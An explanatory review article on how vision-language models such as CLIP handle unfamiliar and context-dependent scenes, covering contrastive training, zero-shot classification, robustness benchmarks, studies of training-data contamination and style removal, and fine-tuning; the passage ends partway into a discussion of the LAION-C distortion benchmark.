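# Reliability of Vision-Language Models on Unfamiliar and Context-Dependent Scenes

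## How image-text models work and what makes a scene unfamiliar

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that handles pictures and text together. Some measure how well a caption fits a picture, while others take a picture and a question and write an answer. People use them to search photo collections, read documents and describe camera recordings. The models learn from very large collections of pictures and text, much of it from the web, and they tend to do well on pictures that resemble this material. It is less clear how well they handle scenes that do not resemble it, or scenes whose meaning comes more from the surroundings than from any single object. Their performance on such scenes depends largely on how they turn a picture into numbers.

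### Matching pictures with captions

The best-known model of the matching kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with the text that came with it (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*).

CLIP consists of two separate neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, of fixed length. Training adjusts the two encoders until the embeddings of a picture and its caption point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point opposite ways. When both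 vectors have length 1, the cosine equals their dot product.

Training proceeds in batches. Take N pictures and their N captions, and write $u_i$ for the embedding of picture i and $v_j$ for the embedding of caption j, all of length 1. There are N × N possible pairings, of which N are real. The encoders should give the real pairs high cosines and the other $N^2-N$ pairs low ones. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, has one half for pictures and one for captions:

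$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\alpha\, u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha\, u_i\cdot v_j}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\alpha\, u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha\, u_j\cdot v_i}}$$

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}})$$

The fraction in the first half is a softmax, a formula that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Here it gives the probability of picking the right caption for picture i from all N captions in the batch. The second half does the same in the other direction, from a caption to the N pictures, which is why the loss is called "symmetric". The factor α multiplies the cosines before the softmax. Training adjusts α along with the model's other parameters, starting from about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable without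 the cap.

CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so each picture had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. An earlier version predicted captions word by word, but it learned to recognise object classes three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Replacing the baseline's task with the contrastive one, matching pictures to captions, made learning another four times faster. However, the contrastive task only trains the model to separate the right caption from the others in the batch, so it gives the model no reason to learn details of a scene that never help with this separation.

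Other contrastive image-text models use the same idea but differ in how they are trained. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's ALIGN learned from more than a billion noisy image-text pairs. SigLIP, also from Google, replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, so that it judges separately whether each picture and caption match. According to *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), this removes the need to compare across the whole batch, and many later models have adopted SigLIP for that reason.

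### Choosing a label

A model that matches pictures with captions can also classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user lists the possible labels, such as "dog", "wolf" and "fox", and puts each into a sentence like "A photo of a dog." The text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, and the image encoder turns the picture into one. The program then computes the cosine between the picture's embedding and each sentence's embedding, multiplies the cosines by α, applies a softmax and reports the label with the highest probability.

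The wording around a label affects accuracy. Web captions are rarely a single word, and single words are often ambiguous. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, by using the template "A photo of a" alone, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 templates. Their best CLIP model reached 76.2% without using any of the labels on ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. This matches the original ResNet-50, an older and widely used image classifier that was trained on those labels.

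Now suppose the cosines for dog, wolf and fox come out at 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and α stands at its ceiling of 100. The scores going into the softmax are 30, 25 and 20, and the probability of "dog" is

$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{25}+e^{20}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5}+e^{-10}}\approx 0.993$$

"Dog" gets 99.3%, "wolf" about 0.7% and "fox" almost nothing. This near-certainty comes from multiplying a gap of only 0.05 between the cosines for "dog" and "wolf" by 100. Without the multiplication, the same three cosines would have given 35%, 33% and 32%. The formula doesn't guarantee that such a percentage matches how often the model is right, so this match, called calibration, has to be measured.

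The percentages depend only on the differences between the cosines. Cosines of 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02 would also give 99.3% for the first label, even though all three captions fit the picture much worse. If the program is given a picture of a bicycle and the same three animal labels, the percentages will still add up to 100, and one of the animals will still rank first.

The accuracy of zero-shot classification always depends on the list of labels as well as the model. Radford and colleagues, who built CLIP, note that a developer can define any class and "the model will provide some result". They ran CLIP on 10,000 face photographs with a set of labels for race and gender, to which they had added labels for criminals and for animals. CLIP put 35.0% of the children aged three to nine in one of the criminal or animal classes. When the researchers added the label "child" and ran the same model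 on the same photographs, the figure fell to 4.3%. Adding a label can also make results worse. In a test on 515 surveillance images, CLIP picked the right description of the scene 91.8% of the time when the alternatives were clearly different, but only 51.1% when they included a near miss, such as a parking lot with a red car where the actual car was white.

People given the same task can decline to answer. Radford and colleagues asked five volunteers to sort 3,669 pet photographs into 37 breeds, with "I don't know" as an option. The volunteers got 54% right overall and 70% of those they chose to answer. CLIP got 93.5% right, but it answered every time. A developer can add a label like "something else", but the text encoder turns it into one more embedding, and the model chooses that label only if its embedding is the closest to the picture's.

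### From matching to describing

A generative vision-language model writes its answer, so it does not need a list of labels. The usual design joins an image encoder to a large language model, which produces text by predicting one word or word-piece (a "token") after another. The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and produces a vector for each. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel picture cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 16 × 16 = 256 vectors. A small connecting network converts these vectors to the size and form that the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model then receives the picture vectors followed by the user's question as one sequence, and continues it with an answer.

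LLaVA, an early open model, is one of the simplest examples. The version in *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model named Vicuna. The more recent Qwen3-VL also has an image encoder, a language model and a network connecting them. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), its developers started from a finished SigLIP 2 encoder and trained it further on pictures of varying resolution. They then trained only the connecting network, on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and the language model frozen (their numbers held fixed). After that they trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens, and on more in later stages.

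An image-text model's answer draws on both the vectors from the picture and what the language model learned from text about what is usually the case. That learned knowledge acts as a prior, an expectation about an object or scene that doesn't depend on the picture. On an ordinary photograph the two sources mostly agree, so a reader can't tell from the answer alone which of them produced it.

Findings about CLIP may apply only partly to these models. The language model can work only with what the encoder passes on, so the encoder limits what the whole model can do, but a better encoder does not always make a better model. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 encoders with three small language models to build 210 models, and tested whether an encoder's quality predicted the performance of the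 finished model. The rank correlation between an encoder's score in a standard classification test (a simple classifier fitted to its outputs) and the finished model's average score was moderate, between 0.48 and 0.59 depending on the language model. Yang and colleagues kept the encoders frozen. Where developers continue training the encoder, as the Qwen Team did, the link to the original encoder's behaviour is probably looser still.

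Some developers have moved away from ready-made encoders. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an open model that uses frozen vision encoders in most sizes but has no encoder in its 12-billion-parameter version. In that version, a single matrix multiplication turns each patch of raw pixels into a vector for the language model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the encoder of its open model Kimi K3 from scratch, together with the language model.

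Researchers disagree about how useful a separately trained encoder is. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares an encoder trained to align with language against DINOv3, which was trained on images alone, and concludes that alignment with language is a precondition for efficient training. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained every part of their models from scratch and counted the computation used for the encoder toward the total. They found that an encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as a CLIP-style one. Both findings can hold, because the first is about choosing a finished encoder and the second is about how to use a fixed computing budget when training from scratch.

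Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, extrapolate from smaller training runs that models without a visual encoder will match models with one at around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training, a small amount by the standards of large current models. They expect tasks that depend on perception, such as captioning, to take considerably more training. Brown and colleagues trained at budgets up to $2.9\times10^{22}$ operations and still found that encoder-free models did worse on questions about pictures. The two teams counted computation differently, and Chen and Ni's team measured prediction loss while Brown's measured answers to questions. Brown's result therefore does not refute the forecast, but it deserves more weight because it was measured rather than extrapolated.

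Outsiders cannot tell whether closed models such as GPT and Gemini contain anything like CLIP. The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a regular scoring of how much AI developers disclose, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its components and architecture. A weakness found in CLIP is therefore a good reason to test a newer model for it, but not evidence that the newer model has it.

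### Four ways for a picture to be unfamiliar

Researchers call a picture out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data, but the term is vague unless they specify how it differs. With a training set of 400 million image-text pairs, the difference is not always obvious, and a picture that looks simple to a person can be unfamiliar to the model. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a decades-old test on which a simple statistical classifier working from raw pixels does better. They searched the training data for similar pictures and found almost none. In their view, CLIP avoids the problem of generalising to new kinds of data, rather than solving it, by training on so much data that nearly everything becomes familiar, though the digits were an exception.

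A picture can be unfamiliar in style, like a pencil sketch of a banana that shows its outline but none of its colour or surface texture. The background can be unfamiliar, as in an ordinary photograph of a banana lying on a tennis court. The combination of objects can be new even though each object and the setting are common, such as a fire hydrant next to the sofa in a living room. Poor image quality from fog, darkness, motion blur, sensor noise or heavy compression can also make a picture unfamiliar, even when nothing in the scene is unusual.

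These differences need separate tests because a model that handles one may not handle another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. It separated synthetic shifts, in which a program alters existing pictures by adding noise or simulated snow, for example, from natural shifts, in which the pictures are unaltered but come from a different source. Models that resisted the synthetic changes were often no better on the natural ones, so results from artificial fog may not predict how a model will do in real fog. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) reports that CLIP models cope better than other classifiers with unusual texture or colour but worse with unusual pose. Real scenes also mix these differences.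 A snow-covered road at night has both an unusual background and poor image quality, and a failure there does not show which of the two caused it.

Context-dependent scenes, in which the right answer changes with the surroundings, are a separate difficulty. A man lying on his back on a beach is probably sunbathing, but on a motorway he probably needs an ambulance. Recognising the man is not enough to tell these situations apart.

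But surroundings also mislead models. Polar bears in photographs usually stand in snow, so snow is a useful cue for "polar bear", but it fails when the bear is on grass. A cue like this, which accompanies a label in the training data but doesn't define it, is called a spurious feature. Radford and colleagues argue that a zero-shot model should be less prone to such shortcuts than a classifier trained on one dataset, because it hasn't learned that dataset's peculiarities. They caution that it can still use any shortcut that appears in both the web and the test set, and snow behind polar bears is plausibly one of those.

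No general rule, such as "ignore the background" or "use the background", works for every task. Snow should matter little when a model names an animal, but it may determine the answer when the model judges whether a pavement is safe to walk on. A test has to change either the object or its surroundings while keeping the other the same, and its designers have to know beforehand whether the change alters the right answer.

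### ImageNet, its variants and effective robustness

Many tests in this field build on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The commonly used version has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to pay phones, and many of its pictures come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Researchers have built other test sets that use some or all of ImageNet's classes with different pictures.

| Test set | What it contains | Main difference from ImageNet |
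|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | Small changes in the crowdsourcing |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | Style |
| ImageNet-R | Art, patterns and other renditions of 200 classes | Style |
| ObjectNet | Real objects, 113 of its classes shared with ImageNet | Random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, 200 classes | Chosen for difficulty |
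| ImageNet-C | ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur or simulated weather | Image quality |

None of the six focuses on odd combinations of objects. ImageNet-A scores also need careful interpretation, because its pictures were chosen for being misclassified by one particular model, a ResNet-50. Classifiers weaker than that model score close to chance and stronger ones improve steeply, so the scores partly reflect how the pictures were selected.

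Comparing two models on these sets is less simple than it looks. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted pictures, by a point. It has also lost 14 points where the first lost 5. Which is more robust? Their answer begins from a regularity among 78 ordinary ImageNet models: accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy on the shifted test very well, almost perfectly in the case of ImageNetV2. A better model does better on both, without any special resistance to the shift. They therefore fit a curve β to the ordinary models, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a given standard accuracy, and define the effective robustness of a model f as what it achieves beyond that:

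$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy on ImageNetV2 is usually 12 points lower than on ImageNet for models trained on ImageNet, and 6 points lower for CLIP. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet, for example, would be expected to score 75 − 12 = 63% on ImageNetV2. If it loses only 6 points, it scores 69%, and its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points. An ordinary model lies on the curve, so its effective robustness is zero.

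Taori and colleagues acknowledge that a change to a model can raise its effective robustness, ρ, while lowering both accuracies. Something close to this happened with classifiers trained to withstand deliberate tampering with pixels. On one test made of neighbouring video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but those built on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without the special training. Taori and colleagues therefore report the change in shifted accuracy, which they call relative robustness, alongside ρ. Effective robustness helps researchers find out what makes models sturdier, but anyone deciding whether to rely on a model needs $\text{acc}_2$ itself. The model in the illustration is six points more accurate than expected and still mislabels 31 of every 100 pictures.

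## Photographs, sketches and the source of CLIP's robustness

Before CLIP, classifiers that did well on ImageNet did much worse on pictures from other sources. For example, Radford and colleagues report that across seven natural shifts, including sketches, artworks and ObjectNet's household objects, a ResNet-101 (a deeper version of ResNet-50) makes five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet's test pictures. Researchers had spent years on training methods meant to fix this, mostly without effect. Taori and colleagues found that among the more accurate classifiers, mainly those trained on far more data than ImageNet contains had positive effective robustness, and even extra data did not always help.

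CLIP did much better in 2021. Its zero-shot models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%. In round numbers, where an ordinary classifier would drop from 76% to 36%, a model with a 75% smaller gap would drop only to 66%.

Radford and colleagues did not know why CLIP was more robust than older classifiers, because it differed from them in several ways. It was trained on more pictures and more varied ones, with captions instead of labels and a different loss. The explanation matters to anyone who relies on such a model. If learning from language makes vision more robust in general, the benefit should extend to styles that are rare on the web, but if it comes from the training pictures, it should be roughly limited to the kinds of pictures in the training set.

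### Data, language or training method

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution (the kinds of pictures it contains), captions during training, written prompts during testing, and the contrastive loss. Captions and pictures usually change together from one dataset to the next, so to vary the captions alone, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's Flickr pictures. They then trained a CLIP model on these pictures with the recovered text as captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with ImageNet's labels. On most of the shifted sets, the two kinds of model followed the same trend, so the captions had added no effective robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

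They also ran the reverse experiment, removing most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP does become robust. The dataset, YFCC-15M, contains about 15 million Flickr pictures with English text. They trained an image encoder on the pictures alone using SimCLR, a method that trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same picture. To turn the encoder into a classifier, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which produced labels for only 11% of the pictures. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions.

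The other candidates explained little. More than a hundred combinations of prompts changed effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, to the same degree as mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet gave little or no benefit. Earlier experiments counted against dataset size, since training on a random part of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. That left the training distribution as the remaining explanation. On this account, language helps indirectly, because captions let developers use varied pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

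The evidence on captions is weaker for sketches than for photographs. The best CLIP model trained on the recovered Flickr text got 31.5% on ImageNet but only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, a score too low to show much difference between training methods.

If the training data explain the result, the way researchers measure robustness also needs another look. Effective robustness compares a model with what its ImageNet accuracy predicts, and ImageNet is home ground for some models and not for others. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed how much this matters. With ImageNet as the standard test, models trained on YFCC looked more robust than models trained on ImageNet. With a standard test built from YFCC, the ImageNet models looked more robust. Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted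 accuracy from both standard tests at once:

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two standard tests, expit is the inverse of logit, and $w_x$, $w_y$ and b are numbers fitted to about a hundred models. For CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned web pictures from the open LAION collection, average effective robustness was 6.0 points when measured with ImageNet alone and 0.0 with both tests.

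So these models did about as well on the shifted sets as their results on ordinary web pictures would suggest. They still labelled more sketches correctly than an ImageNet model of equal ImageNet accuracy, which is what a user would care about. The correction was incomplete for some models, as downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION kept 7.5 points of their advantage on ImageNet-R. The correction also requires knowing the training data, which OpenAI never released for the original CLIP.

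The size of CLIP's advantage depended on the kind of shift. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, a 2023 comparison, found that classifiers trained with ImageNet labels were more accurate than CLIP on most of the robustness sets. The exceptions were ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the two sets that consist of drawings, paintings and other renditions, and the rest of the dispute is mostly about them.

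### Removing near-copies of the test pictures

Fang and colleagues had traced the robustness to the training distribution without saying which of its properties mattered. Because the web is full of drawings, CLIP might have trained on pictures almost identical to the test sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked this on LAION-400M, a collection about as large as OpenAI's. They measured the similarity of two pictures by the cosine between their CLIP embeddings. About 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model was also more accurate on sketches that were more similar to a LAION picture, getting 35% right when the closest picture had a cosine of 0.38 and up to 69% when the cosine was close to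 1.

To find out whether the similar pictures caused the success, they removed them and trained again. For each test picture t, they found its closest match in ImageNet's training set and noted the similarity,

$$m(t)=\max_{x\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,x),$$

where s is the cosine. They then deleted every LAION picture x for which s(t, x) was greater than m(t). After this step LAION contained nothing closer to any test sketch than ImageNet did, so a CLIP model and an ImageNet classifier would face the same distance between training and test.

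The researchers started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION pictures and added ImageNet's training pictures. They then deleted 8.3 million pictures so that the rest were no closer to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet's training pictures are. This lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%, while an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would get roughly 14%. The corresponding deletion for ImageNet-R lowered CLIP's accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%.

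Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of the advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the scale and diversity of the data had led CLIP to learn more general features, but they did not claim to have measured performance on a style absent from training. Their procedure removed training sketches that closely resembled test sketches but left most other sketches in the data.

### Removing the whole style

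A year later, a largely overlapping team returned to those remaining sketches in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes contamination by individual test pictures from contamination by a domain, meaning a whole style. To remove a style from a set of 200 million pictures, the team needed a program that could recognise it.

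They first hand-labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures and 12,000 pictures from standard test sets. A picture counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs and realistic computer renderings do. It counted as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. They labelled collages, pictures that were mostly text and other borderline cases as ambiguous. They then trained several classifiers on the LAION labels, all built on a CLIP encoder, and chose one to detect photographs and another to detect renditions.

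They set the thresholds strictly, so that 98% of the pictures accepted as natural in a validation sample really were natural. As a result, the classifier also rejected more than half of the true photographs. This left 57 million pictures, which they named LAION-Natural, and a separate set of 16 million renditions. Using the classifiers, they also found that at least 7.9% of the pictures in the earlier experiment were renditions before they deleted the near-copies for all six test sets, and at least 6.4% were afterwards.

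Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues also removed pictures of the wrong style from the test sets. Several collections that researchers treat as one style, including ImageNet-R, had at least 5% of their pictures in the other style. Photographs in a test of drawings make a model trained on photographs look better at drawings than it is.

Then they trained CLIP models of the same design on equal numbers of pictures and tested them on the cleaned sets. The photograph column averages results over five test sets, and the rendition column averages results over seven.

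| Training set (57 million pictures each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was less than half as high, while accuracy on photographs was slightly higher. The random sample also contains many of the ambiguous pictures that LAION-Natural leaves out, which could explain some of the difference. But the training set in the third row was made by only swapping 13 million of the photographs for renditions, and this more than doubled accuracy on renditions.

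The 2024 paper describes CLIP's apparent ability to cope with new styles as an "illusion". That is close to right for sketches and paintings, though 17.8% accuracy is still far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. The same experiments suggest it is wrong for new kinds of photograph. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION, so varied web photographs were enough to produce that part of CLIP's advantage.

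A model also doesn't need many examples of a style. The team estimates that 8% to 14% of LAION consists of renditions, so the random sample held perhaps 5 to 8 million of them, yet the model trained on it did nearly as well as the one trained on the mixture with 13 million. In further tests, models that began with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs evidently improves accuracy on drawings, though far less efficiently than training on drawings does.

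### New combinations of style and object

Deleting the sketches closest to the test set lowered performance by 5 points, while deleting all renditions lowered it by more than 20. One possible explanation for the difference is that a model can combine what it has learned separately. A model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of many other things may recognise a sketch of a dog, although it could not do so if it had never seen any sketches. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, as distinct from domain generalisation, which means handling a style that is missing from training entirely.

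Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested both by controlling which styles and classes went into training. They used DomainNet, which shows the same classes as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very crude "quickdraw" line drawings. They divided the classes into two groups and tested every model on the same group in the held-out style. The table gives their results for sketches. All the training sets were of comparable size.

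| Training pictures | Accuracy on test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs, plus sketches of the other group of classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs and all other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, other styles, and sketches of the other group | 28.1% |
| Photographs, other styles, and sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| Photographs, other styles, and sketches of all classes, including the tested ones | 44.3% |

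Adding a variety of styles to the training set, such as clip art and paintings, raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points even when the set contained no sketches. Adding sketches of some classes then made results slightly worse on the other classes, which is surprising because more sketches should help.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using sketch style as a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a fixed group of classes, the model can learn that sketches always belong to that group, which is wrong for every test picture. To check, they replaced those sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, about halfway to the level reached with sketches of the tested classes. They suggest that this also explains the 2023 result, since the pruned LAION collection still held sketches of many other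 things. That seems plausible, though they did not test it on LAION.

A model trained on doodles of some classes rarely recognized doodles of other classes, even though its training set included all the other styles. Its accuracy was 50.7% on the classes it had seen as doodles and 1.7% on the rest. Kempf and colleagues first thought that training captions naming the style had pushed the doodles into a separate region of the embedding space, so they trained again with captions that never mentioned style. The embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on doodles of the unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

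Kempf and colleagues then identified the neurons in the image encoder that contributed most to the model's answer for each class and style. They traced the strongest connections leading into those neurons and compared the resulting networks, or circuits, between styles. Doodles shared fewer neurons with the other styles than those styles shared with one another, and their circuits were less similar, scoring 0.218 on a similarity measure compared with 0.268 for the other styles. In models that generalised better, pictures of the same class in different styles had more of their strongest features in common. Adding the other styles to photograph-only training raised this overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches.

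The internal evidence fits the idea that a model recognises a new combination only if it processes the two styles in partly the same way. However, this evidence is only correlational, since nobody made a model use the same circuits for both styles and then tested whether it began to recognise new doodles. The difference in circuit similarity is also small compared with the collapse in accuracy.

Kempf and colleagues also qualify the earlier finding on language. They trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures, and these also became more robust as the styles grew more varied, but CLIP was consistently more robust. They attribute the difference to the richer information in captions. Language supervision may therefore help somewhat when the pictures are varied enough, although Fang and colleagues found no measurable benefit on ImageNet pictures alone.

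### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Developers often fine-tune CLIP for a particular job by training it further on labelled pictures from that job. This usually raises accuracy on similar pictures but often removes much of the robustness. Radford and colleagues saw a similar effect even when they left the encoder unchanged and only fitted a simple classifier to its outputs on ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven test sets that differ from ImageNet fell slightly, with losses of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Of the seven, only ImageNetV2, which copies ImageNet's collection procedure, improved clearly.

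Part of the loss in effective robustness comes from how it is calculated. The baseline predicts higher shifted accuracy when ImageNet accuracy rises, so a model that improves on ImageNet and stays the same on the shifted sets loses effective robustness without getting worse. But accuracy also fell on individual sets, even though the encoder was unchanged. The embeddings still contained the information that had helped with sketches. The new classifier weighted that information by how well it separated ImageNet photographs, so cues that work only on those photographs would count as much as any others. Radford and colleagues raised this explanation but said they could not confirm it.

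Full fine-tuning changes the encoder as well. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) compared 16 CLIP encoders before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Fine-tuning reduced robustness in every design they tested, though a significant part survived for almost all the original training sets. In many of the robust encoders, a few components of the output vector were far larger than the rest. This can be measured by kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 for values that follow a bell curve and much higher when a few values dominate. Fine-tuning lowered the kurtosis, and the encoders with no robustness had values near 3. Low kurtosis could therefore be a useful warning sign for a model whose training data are secret, but the result does not establish that the large components cause the robustness.

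Weight averaging is a cheap way to get some of the loss back. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the original model and $\theta_1$ for those of the fine-tuned one, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, α = 1 the tuned model, and α = 0.5 the midpoint. The result is one network of the usual size, so it takes no more compute to run. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually stays near them. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense, because the same function can be in different parts of each. Crabbé and colleagues found that as they moved between the two sets of weights, kurtosis closely followed effective robustness.

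Shi and colleagues measured the benefit of WiSE-FT, a version of this method, on LAION-trained CLIP models that they fine-tuned on ImageNet. With ImageNet as the only standard test, average effective robustness was −1.3 points after plain fine-tuning and 8.3 after weight averaging. On sketches, it was 3.5 after plain fine-tuning and 16.8 after weight averaging. Under their stricter measure, which uses two standard tests, the averages were 2.0 and 4.7, so much of the apparent gain disappeared. They drew no firm conclusion because it is unclear what the "training distribution" of an averaged model is. The approach is still in use, and *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) lists it among the standard ways to adapt CLIP while trying to keep its robustness.

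How much fine-tuning harms CLIP depends on the target dataset. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, tested it on 33 other datasets and scored how much each differed from ImageNet. The tuned model did worse on datasets that differed more, with a correlation of −0.76. The score combined the unfamiliarity of the pictures with that of the class names. Taken separately, the class names gave a correlation of −0.61 and the pictures only −0.10, so in this experiment unfamiliar class names predicted failure much better than unfamiliar pictures did.

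Adaptation can also help a great deal where the original model performs poorly. *SHED*, a 2026 paper on adapting CLIP to new domains, includes results for CoOp, a method that keeps both encoders fixed and learns only vectors that take the place of the words around each label. On TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife pictures from camera traps, CoOp raised average accuracy from 33.4% to 47.0%, although accuracy at one of the four camera locations fell from 51.2% to 41.4%. CoOp did worse than unmodified CLIP on PACS and VLCS, two collections of ordinary objects.

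### From millions of pictures to billions

The experiments that control training data most tightly use small datasets by current standards. Kempf and colleagues used base collections of about 0.5 to 10 million images, and LAION-Natural has 57 million. Newer CLIP models have been trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion. It is unclear whether training on two billion photographs would teach a model to recognize sketches.

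Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues expect that a model trained only on photographs would not catch up, even with far more data. They trained models on sets of 4 to 57 million pictures. At each size across this 14-fold range, the photograph-only model was about 40% as accurate on renditions as a model trained on a random sample of the same size. Two billion pictures would be a further 35-fold increase, though, and the ratio may not hold that far. Once the model trained on mixed pictures nears the maximum score on a test, the photograph-only model can catch up because the other has little room left to improve.

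Training a model on billions of pictures with one style removed would be very expensive, so Son and colleagues instead tried to make a trained CLIP model unlearn a style. They trained it further to make its embeddings of DomainNet pictures hard to distinguish from its embeddings of random noise, and included ordinary captioned pictures to preserve its other abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%. But accuracy also fell from 54.2% to 48.8% on ImageNet, and only from 32.3% to 30.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. The procedure seems to have damaged the model's handling of DomainNet in particular, and the model in general, more than it removed sketches as a style, so it is weak evidence about how a model trained without sketches would behave.

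Another approach is to create pictures that are unlikely to appear even in a collection of billions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests anything unfamiliar, because its distortions, such as blur, noise and compression, are common on the web. They designed six artificial distortions to replace it. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. The task was to sort the distorted pictures into 16 broad classes such as "bird" and "boat".

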